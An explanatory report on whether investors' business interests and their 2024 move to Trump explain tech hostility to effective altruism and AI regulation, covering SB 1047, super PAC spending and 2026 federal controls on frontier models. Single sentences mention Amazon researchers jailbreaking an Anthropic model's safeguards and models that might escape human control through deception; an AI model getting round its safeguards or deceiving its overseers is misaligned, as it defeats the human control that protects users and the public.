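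Thiel does sometimes apply the principle to his own side. According to Reason, he said he worried that Vice President JD Vance, his close political ally, was too close to the Pope, because he fears any union of religious and state power. He also described the United States as the natural candidate both to resist a world state and to become one. He would have had little reason to say either if he only wanted to attack regulators.

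Critics who do not invest in AI companies, including Rao, make some of the same complaints. Like Andreessen, Jacobs does not believe that AI will cause human extinction, though his reasons are different. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that the industry's leaders spread needless fear, and in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley* he describes them as having spent a period "cosplaying as solemn x-risk sages". So the objections do not depend on an investor's interests, although Rao and Newport are much less inclined than Andreessen to treat AI companies as heroes.

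People with similar financial interests have also reached opposite conclusions. The investor at Point Nine, who works in the same trade as Andreessen, rejected his argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and Tuddenham reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed him. All three run companies that make money from AI. Owning a share of the industry evidently does not determine what someone believes about its dangers, but a leading laboratory and an investor in its smaller rivals may have different reasons to welcome a slower pace.

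## Did the threat of AI regulation to their businesses drive the critics?

Governments began to regulate the most powerful AI models soon after technologists began attacking effective altruism. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on these models in October 2023, and California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Few start-ups would have had direct duties under either, but the rules could still have cost their investors money. Effective altruists had funded some of the policy work behind the rules.

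### What would the rules have required?

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required the commerce secretary to make any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations report its training plans, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. At full capacity, such a cluster could reach the threshold for a model in just under 12 days.

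For a large laboratory, the reporting rules meant paperwork and some loss of secrecy, since they did not require a licence or make developers liable for harm. The rules could also have affected smaller companies. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower than for other models, and a biotechnology start-up might reach it. The order also set no minimum spending, so more companies would have reached the thresholds as computing got cheaper, unless the government raised them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on national defence. An investor could reasonably wonder what else a president might demand under such a law.

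SB 1047 borrowed concepts from the order, as the law blog Inside Global Tech notes, but went much further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

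The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could face damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the penalty could reach $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that existing state law already made people responsible for injuries they caused through lack of ordinary care. The bill mainly added duties that applied before any harm occurred.

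Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that he was concerned about which models it covered. In his veto message, he complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was almost the opposite of the investors' complaint that the bill would crush small companies.

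A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but its most extensive requirements apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Donald Trump had already rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. Trump's own order of June 2026 relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

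### Who stood to lose?

| Business | Duties under Biden's order | Duties under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory training a frontier model | Reports on training, security and test results | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, possible penalties and damages |
| Start-up building on another company's model | None | None, unless it spent over $10 million on further training of a covered model |
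| Publisher of a large open-weight model | Same as a laboratory | Same as a laboratory, including for copies that other people alter cheaply |
| Cloud-computing provider | Reports on its largest clusters | Checks on large customers, seven years of records, ability to shut down their models |

SB 1047 created the most difficulty for publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a company has published the parameters, it cannot withdraw the model or cut off a dangerous customer, as a laboratory that keeps its model on its own computers can. The bill partly allowed for this by requiring a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that altered copies, including those with their safeguards removed, did not pose an unreasonable risk. The original developer stayed responsible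 unless somebody else trained the model further using a large amount of computing that cost more than $10 million.

The bill could have affected even the start-ups it exempted. If a company such as Meta had decided its next model was too risky to publish, start-ups that used its models for free would have had to pay a laboratory instead. Nobody can know whether Meta would have stopped, but this is more plausible than a ten-person company facing annual audits.

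Smaller companies had more to fear from earlier drafts of the bill. The version that the Judiciary Committee analysed also covered models below the computing threshold if people could reasonably expect them to perform as well as those above it. An investor who opposed the bill in spring 2024 was therefore objecting to a broader proposal than the one that reached Newsom.

Investors' exposure depended on what they owned. A fund with shares in a leading laboratory would bear part of its compliance costs, but might gain if the rules held back competitors. A fund full of start-ups had little to gain and might lose even if small companies were exempt, because its investments were bets that some of those companies would grow large enough for the law to apply.

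### How did effective altruism come to look like the source?

In October 2023, the month of Biden's order, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

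The practice was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for people to work temporarily in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows, its first $2.9 million. The foundation had also given $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Helen Toner worked. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that this was almost all of the centre's funding at the time. Ben Buchanan, who worked at the centre, joined the Biden administration while Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

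Three groups sponsored SB 1047 in California. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The other two had weaker links to effective altruism. Encode Justice began as a youth organisation, and Economic Security Project Action campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopolies.

An investor who looked into the support for AI regulation would therefore keep finding Open Philanthropy. That made a scattered set of grants look like a single campaign, and in part it was one, since the foundation openly wanted governments to take the risks of advanced AI seriously. But it had many allies with other motives. Biden's executive order reflects a central worry of AI safety, since it covers models that might escape human control through deception. It also addresses algorithmic discrimination and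 job losses, which civil rights groups and trade unions cared about long before they had heard of effective altruism.

Politico's sources made a very different accusation from the investors'. They feared that the fellows' focus on long-term risks would benefit the technology industry by distracting Congress from immediate rules that would restrict it. Lazzaro also compared the fellowships with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022, so the movement was far from the only interest trying to influence Washington.

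### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle devised the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain how moralists and profiteers come to support the same rule. The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on religious grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they profited when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

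Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in his June 2023 essay. In his version, the Baptists sincerely feared that AI would destroy humanity, while the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to shield a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. He warned that the bootleggers tend to get what they want from such alliances, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis. He had some reason to be suspicious, because Sam Altman had told a Senate hearing three weeks earlier that the government should license the most capable models.

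Regulation can hurt small companies more than large ones, because many of its costs do not shrink with the size of the company. Suppose lawyers, auditors and safety staff cost $10 million a year. That would be half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales, but about 0.015% of Anthropic's, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. A large company could rationally support a rule that cost it money if it ruined smaller competitors.

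SB 1047 had an exemption for small companies, which reverses this effect. The theory also predicts that established laboratories would have supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. A defender of the theory could reply that they were waiting for weaker federal rules that they could shape more easily, and OpenAI did say that frontier models should be regulated at the federal level. Even so, the companies' opposition suggests that the bill would have done little to protect them.

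The theory applies equally well to the bill's opponents. Some academics objected to SB 1047 because they believe in open science, and many programmers regard freely shared software almost as a moral cause. They can be seen as the Baptists, with venture capitalists who own shares in open-weight companies as the bootleggers. The critics in Politico's report used similar reasoning when they suspected sincere altruists of helping the laboratories. Anyone can accuse a sincere opponent of serving someone else's profits, but that doesn't show the opponent is wrong. The theory is therefore most useful for predicting who will gain from a particular rule.

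### The money on both sides

In July 2024, with SB 1047 before the legislature and days before they endorsed Trump, Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to technology start-ups, which they named "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the giants. They described how successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind" them by lobbying for rules that newcomers cannot meet. They promised to support politicians who helped start-ups and oppose those who did not, whatever their party or their views on anything else.

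The firm came close to stating a commercial motive openly when it said that its political work was "entirely focused" on defending the kind of company it invests in. The two men also argue that start-ups are the source of America's prosperity and military strength, so they would deny that the policy merely serves their fund. They may be right about the country, but they promised to judge politicians on one issue that affects their own business, which is what one would expect if their motive were commercial.

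In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, which left all 50 states free to regulate the industry. Eight weeks later a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that the network began with $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, among its biggest donors.

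By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings suggest a lower total. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) cited a tally of those filings showing more than $75 million raised and $23.5 million spent.

Supporters of stronger AI safeguards had money too. The Public First network started a few months after Leading the Future to counter its influence. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026)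 puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors on all sides at more than $180 million.

The networks disagree less than their spending suggests. An article on Democratic congressman Ted Lieu's official website says both support some guardrails and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree over whether a federal standard should override state laws, as one would expect if the fight were about business costs, since a single national rule is cheaper to follow than 50 different ones.

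Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that in the same month Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race after criticising the money that AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs" put into politics.

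Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won a congressional primary in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. The network's backers evidently did not expect voters to share their enthusiasm for AI.

In the November general election the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. In its largest competitive race, it backed Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan puts the spending by two linked super PACs at $4.8 million, while White (2026) counts nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

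Public First's results were mixed as well. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado congressman who lost, and $960,000 on Rhett Marques of Alabama in a primary, but he went on to lose the general election. White calculates that crypto and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, so the total doesn't show how voters judged AI.

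By autumn some of the industry's donors were becoming discouraged. According to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the subject "so much of a distraction". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Spending $25 million is good evidence of how much Andreessen and Horowitz cared, but weaker evidence of why. Someone who sincerely believed that regulation would lead to deaths would spend the money in the same places as someone who wanted to protect their investments. The elections also revealed a commercial problem that lobbying could not solve. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped decide important races. Anyone who makes the public more afraid of AI therefore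 threatens the companies that need those data centres, whether or not a law follows.

### Was Anthropic trying to capture its regulators?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He said Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described AI as something people grow rather than make and do not fully understand.

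Sacks claimed both that Anthropic spread fear to gain an advantage and that the rules it wanted would protect large companies from small ones, but either claim could be true without the other.

The evidence for a cynical motive at Anthropic is weak. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drawing on long experience of corporate spin, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one journalist's impression, but Amodei's record supports it. He worked on AI safety and advised Open Philanthropy before Anthropic existed, when he had no company to protect. Even Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who calls Anthropic hypocritical for building the technology it warns about, accepts that its employees are genuinely worried. Shapira objects that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem, which can be true even if its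 employees are sincere.

Sacks later softened this part of the charge. On the All-In podcast on 27 March 2026, he allowed that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to a paraphrase by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign site that supports his side of the argument. The paraphrase fits what the site quotes him as saying next. "Regardless", he considered it a form of regulatory capture, because it "plays into the hands of the big companies". He described his objection as partly philosophical.

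If Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, though, they are not fear-mongering in the usual sense, and "capture" becomes a prediction about how the rules would affect competition. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks went beyond this milder claim in August 2026, again accusing Amodei of pursuing regulatory capture (the DMV is the agency that issues driving licences in many US states).

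His prediction is somewhat plausible. Sacks said Anthropic wanted to make companies get Washington's permission before releasing new models or selling AI chips anywhere in the world. Such a system would suit a company with the money to wait and staff who knew the officials. It would be much harder on a start-up with six months of cash left, and on developers of open-weight models, which nobody can take back if a permit expires.

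Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or training costs. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, supports this, because its revenue threshold is $500 million a year and very few start-ups earn that much. An exemption helps less if a start-up hopes to build a frontier model, but computing is a far bigger obstacle than audits for such a company. If it can raise the $100 million or more needed to train a model, it can probably pay for a safety plan.

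Anthropic may still have gained a modest advantage over its larger rivals, such as OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It had published a safety policy in September 2023, two years before SB 53 required one, so it had to change little to comply. Laboratories with weaker policies had to change more. However, this advantage does nothing to keep out the start-ups that Sacks said he wanted to protect.

Anthropic was also more cautious about SB 1047 than its critics imply. In July 2024 it asked for amendments that would have reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and after lawmakers amended the bill, it said only that the benefits likely outweighed the costs. This is weaker support than one would expect from a company trying to capture its regulator, though the attempt to weaken the bill is some evidence that Anthropic had commercial worries.

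### When interests and opinions diverge

Elon Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have covered his company, xAI. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given money to Public First Action, according to the group, even though many people at such companies own shares that stricter rules might devalue. These people put safety ahead of their apparent interests, or thought that regulation would help their companies in the long run by preventing a disaster.

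Andreessen's investments complicate the commercial explanation. His firm bought shares in OpenAI in 2023 and in xAI in 2024. If regulation would create a protected cartel of large laboratories, as he argued, those shares would have become more valuable, yet he campaigned against it. This is some evidence of his sincerity. But the firm had also invested in many start-ups and in Mistral, a French publisher of open-weight models, so opposing the rules could still have been the best choice for the portfolio as a whole.

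Vinod Khosla, like Andreessen, is a venture capitalist who has attacked effective altruism, but in March 2024 the two quarrelled in public about open-source AI. Their investments conflicted most sharply on this question, and each man took the side that suited his own. Khosla, who has a stake in OpenAI, compared publishing advanced models to publishing the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Andreessen, whose start-ups benefit from free models, ridiculed the idea.

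The commercial explanation has more trouble explaining when the hostility began. Andreessen dismissed fears about AI in April 2022, and the founders of effective accelerationism began mocking effective altruism the following month, when no American government was close to regulating frontier models. But it explains well how the hostility grew. Andreessen's essay followed Altman's call for licences, the Little Tech Agenda appeared during the fight over SB 1047, and Sacks accused Anthropic soon after SB 53 became law. The hostility did not fade when Trump rescinded Biden's order, but by then the main threat of regulation came from the states.

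Critics who do not run AI funds have different targets from those who do. Venkatesh Rao objects to effective altruists' whole way of reasoning, and Cal Newport criticizes the leaders of AI companies as harshly as he criticizes anyone else. Sacks and the backers of Leading the Future have concentrated on the part of the movement that wants to regulate AI, and have said little about its other causes, such as malaria nets.

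## Did the industry's 2024 move towards Trump cause the hostility?

Much of the hostility to effective altruism is older than the tech right's alliance with Donald Trump, although the alliance looks like an obvious cause. The tech right are the founders and investors who publicly moved to Trump's side around the 2024 election. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who became leading members, announced on 16 July 2024 that they were backing him for president. A dispute over AI regulation was one of the reasons these investors gave for changing sides. Two years later, the administration they had helped to elect was attacking effective altruism by name.

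### Who moved, and what reasons did they give?

Andreessen and Horowitz explained their decision to endorse Trump in a 90-minute podcast, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) summarises their main complaints about the Biden administration, which concerned taxes, AI and cryptocurrency.

Andreessen called the Biden Treasury's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains the "final straw". People worth more than $100 million would pay 25% a year on any rise in the value of assets they had not sold. A founder that wealthy whose shares rose by $40 million in a funding round would owe $10 million in cash, and might have to sell part of the company to pay. Andreessen predicted that the tax would end venture capital firms like his.

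Their firm had invested heavily in cryptocurrency, and they accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of going outside the law to crush the industry through case-by-case enforcement. According to Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024), they took this grievance the most personally. Hetzner points out that they did not mention the FTX fraud, which had helped prompt the scrutiny. By making regulators stricter, the fraud may therefore have pushed some investors towards Trump, whatever they thought of Sam Bankman-Fried's philosophy.

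Andreessen said Biden's executive order on AI would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel like that of the oil-exporting countries. Trump's platform promised to repeal the order. Andreessen also claimed that the White House had told him it could make whole areas of mathematics secret, as the government had done with nuclear physics. Hetzner gives no evidence for this conversation beyond Andreessen's account.

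Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks their real grievance was a lack of access. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes long passages of the podcast in which the two men complain that they could not meet Biden and that the SEC's chair had turned down at least half a dozen requests. Trump, by contrast, had spent three hours at dinner with them. Yet by their own account they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, who heard their case and evidently did not accept it.

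Other investors and founders gave different reasons or none. When David Sacks endorsed Trump in June 2024, he cited the economy, foreign policy, the border and what he saw as unfair prosecutions of Trump. Fortune (2024) reports that a fundraiser he hosted in San Francisco brought in $12 million. On 13 July, soon after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally, Elon Musk endorsed him in a short post that gave no reasons.

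None of these men named effective altruism as a main reason for supporting Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz did name AI policy, which suggests that their opposition to AI regulation helped cause their move to the right, rather than the reverse.

### How far did the rest of the industry move?

Most of the industry's political money had not moved by July 2024. Fast Company's *How Biden's AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* described the shift as mostly a social media and podcast phenomenon. It cited a *Wired* review of federal filings, which found that the top 20 venture capital firms and their employees had given twice as much to Democrats as to Republicans in that election cycle. Even crypto investors were split, although Axios found they leaned towards Trump.

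These totals stop in the middle of the campaign, before Musk became one of Trump's largest donors. They also combine partners with junior staff, who have much less influence over what a firm says in public. They are good evidence that the tech right was a minority of the industry, but a minority that included Musk and Andreessen could still have a large effect.

The best data on founders' opinions come from a February 2017 survey by Broockman and colleagues of nearly 700 technology entrepreneurs, whose companies had raised more than $19.6 billion. According to Good Authority, the median respondent was a millionaire who ran a company with 100 employees. Three quarters had voted for Hillary Clinton over Trump in 2016, according to a Cato Institute commentary on the survey.

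Broockman and colleagues also surveyed more than 1,100 donors to political parties for comparison. The entrepreneurs were typically at least as liberal as Democratic donors on redistribution, social issues and globalisation, but their views on government regulation closely resembled those of Republican donors. This combination was rare among the other groups in the study. It also differed from ordinary libertarianism, which more than 75% of the entrepreneurs rejected.

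Broockman and colleagues also surveyed students at Stanford University, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Computer science students already held many of the entrepreneurs' views, while biology students did not. Most of these students had no company to protect, so self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although some will have expected to found one. The researchers attribute the dislike of regulation partly to a general liking for markets and entrepreneurship.

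A founder could therefore vote for Clinton while resenting regulators, and later oppose an AI safety bill without changing party or views. The survey is indirect evidence, though, because it predates any American government's attempt to regulate frontier models, and the founders' most conservative views concerned the labour market. Someone who wants to be free to hire and fire may still accept safety tests for a dangerous product.

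### How did effective altruism end up on the other side?

Republicans could easily treat effective altruism as part of the opposition. About 70% of its members lean left, and its two best-known donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to Democrats. Open Philanthropy had funded a research centre at Georgetown whose staff included a future Biden official. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who used to work at Andreessen's firm, said the AI safety lobby had been allied with the left.

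Some of Trump's supporters went much further. After Vice President JD Vance gave a speech on AI in Paris in February 2025, the newsletter From the New World blamed "the influence of SBF and Moskovitz" for British and European policies that it said were harming American AI companies. It is implausible that two donors had so much influence over the policy of 28 countries, but the accusation shows how a Trump supporter could see safety rules, foreign regulators and the Democrats' donors as one opponent.

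The movement's politics explain why Republicans were ready to attack it, but not why technologists disliked it. Effective altruists' politics were typical of Silicon Valley, where three quarters of the surveyed entrepreneurs had voted for Clinton and rich founders had long given more to Democrats. Having a Democratic donor became a liability in the industry only when some of its most powerful people switched to supporting Republicans.

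### Did the endorsements come first?

The election was probably not the original cause, because the hostility predates it. The founders of effective accelerationism were mocking effective altruism in 2022. Andreessen attacked it in March 2023, and Vinod Khosla and Brian Armstrong blamed it for the OpenAI crisis that November. All of this happened at least six months before Sacks endorsed Trump.

But people usually endorse a candidate after their views have changed, so July 2024 may be too late a starting point. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, suggested that technology elites were already moving right on issues other than regulation, such as Covid lockdowns, the renewed emphasis on racial equity after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, and free speech. He had no survey evidence for this and called it a conjecture. If he was right, Andreessen's complaint about a "communist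 impulse" in effective altruism could be an early part of the same shift. But this would not explain e/acc's early followers, who seem to have been split about evenly between left and right.

The alliance had a clearer effect on what happened after the election. In his Paris speech, Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes this as a common view among Trump's officials at the time. Andreessen had published much the same argument on a website in June 2023. By 2025 people who agreed with him were running federal AI policy, and Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture while serving in the White House.

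### Did people's politics predict their views?

Khosla opposed Trump in 2024, yet he had called the OpenAI directors' effective altruism a "religion". In September 2026, Axios quoted another critic who was a Democratic donor. So technologists did not have to support Trump to attack the movement. Trump's supporters may still have been more hostile on average, but finding out would take a survey of founders and investors, which nobody seems to have done.

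Supporting Trump did not make people oppose AI safety either. Musk supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, about six weeks after endorsing Trump. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to test and approve powerful AI models before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites a poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test models and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threatened national security. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules, so its questions may have favoured them. Even so, the results suggest that many of Trump's voters wanted the kind of government oversight that Andreessen feared.

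The tech right was therefore one faction in Trump's coalition, and it already held its view of AI regulation when it joined. A voter who simply adopted the views of others on the right could as easily have adopted Bannon's.

### What did Trump's government do to AI models?

In spring 2026 the tech right's principles conflicted with its loyalty to Trump. In April Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help, to a small group of companies. The White House blocked Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, and officials began to discuss a formal review of new models before release, an idea Trump's appointees had mocked when it was Biden's.

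The first version of the executive order invited companies to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing at the last moment, then signed a revised version in early June. According to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, companies would share new frontier models for testing, and the government would have exclusive access for up to 30 days to any model whose hacking ability passed a classified threshold. Participation was still voluntary.

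Within two weeks the government went much further. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for general use. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to get around its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night.

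Two weeks later, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners that officials had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls on Fable 5 had ended. The company also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

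Biden's order required developers to report their safety tests, but it did not let officials block a release. In June 2026 Trump's government forced two models off the market and restricted a third without publishing the standard they had to meet. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described this as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained that Biden's government treated crypto the same way.

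### Did the investors keep quiet?

Masnick recalls that Andreessen described Biden's approach as a tyranny beyond anything twentieth-century communists and fascists had imagined, a remark quoted in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*. When Trump imposed harsher controls, Masnick says, he heard only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz. Masnick is openly contemptuous of both men, whom he accuses of embracing fascism, and he understates Biden's order when he presents it as voluntary, but his claim that they stayed silent is specific enough to check.

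It is wrong about the tech right as a whole, because some of its members fought the first plan and won. Kahn reports that Sacks called Trump on 21 May to object to the order, and that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made similar calls. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March but still attended briefings, where he had reportedly said he would not oppose the plan. He then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system in practice and slow new models, and that a future government could easily make it compulsory.

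Sacks applied his usual argument to a president he had helped to elect and to a measure milder than the controls that followed, which is evidence that he meant it. The evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg were sincere is weaker, since both were developing advanced models that the government would have tested. But OpenAI and Anthropic also develop such models, and both had indicated that they favoured the order.

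Sacks was much less consistent in June, when he defended an order that had shut down a commercial product. Three weeks earlier, he had opposed voluntary tests. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He had previously said Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies".

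Sacks's two positions can be reconciled. A government might reasonably act against one dangerous flaw without wanting to approve every new model, just as it can recall a faulty car without licensing car designs. Sacks also wrote that the problem should be "easily resolved", so he may have expected the shutdown to last only a few days. But others disputed the danger. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's research, thought it would help network defenders more than attackers. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws. Eight months after accusing the company of fear-mongering, Sacks was relying on the dangers of its technology to justify the government's order.

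Andreessen and Horowitz fit Masnick's charge better, though the only evidence is that he found no public sign that they regretted supporting Trump. They may have complained privately, as Sacks and Musk had done in May, or kept quiet because they expected the dispute to end quickly, as it did.

Andreessen and Horowitz may also have changed their minds about the danger. Horowitz said in the 2024 podcast, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." Transformer argues that Mythos was such an event, because a model with its hacking skills would have forced any government to respond. If Horowitz agreed, he would have been following his own rule. This explanation fits Andreessen less well, because he had dismissed the idea of dangerous AI for years and had good reason to say so if Mythos had changed his mind. It also doesn't explain why neither man objected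 to the government's method, since someone who accepts that Mythos needed regulation can still ask for published rules.

Fear of retaliation is a more plausible explanation than loyalty to Trump. PYMNTS relays a *Politico* report in which an adviser to leading AI laboratories said the labs seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Companies were reluctant to press the White House in case it imposed export controls on them as well. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives did tell *Politico* that Trump's approach was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was not part of the tech right in 2024, said nothing in public about Anthropic's dispute, though as a competitor he had another reason to stay out of it. If people with no particular loyalty to Trump kept quiet, loyalty need not explain why Andreessen and Horowitz did.

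Some people did object openly. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI policy, said shortly before plans for a review became public that federal policy on frontier AI was heading in a worse direction than under Biden. After the controls on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. A supporter of Trump's original policy could therefore hold both presidents to the same standard. Ball is a policy analyst, however, and did not have a fund invested in AI companies that the government could punish.

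The investor Jason Calacanis, who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks, gave a less flattering explanation for the tech right's tolerance of Trump. In an interview that Masnick quotes, Calacanis said that business people like transactions and would rather "bend the knee" to a president who listens than be ignored. They were upset with Biden, he said, "because Biden didn't return their calls". He was talking mainly about tariffs and said he was describing other people's views, so this is not direct evidence about Andreessen. But it would explain why an investor might accept a rule from Trump that he had condemned under Biden. He could hope to get Trump's rule changed with a phone call, as Sacks had in May.

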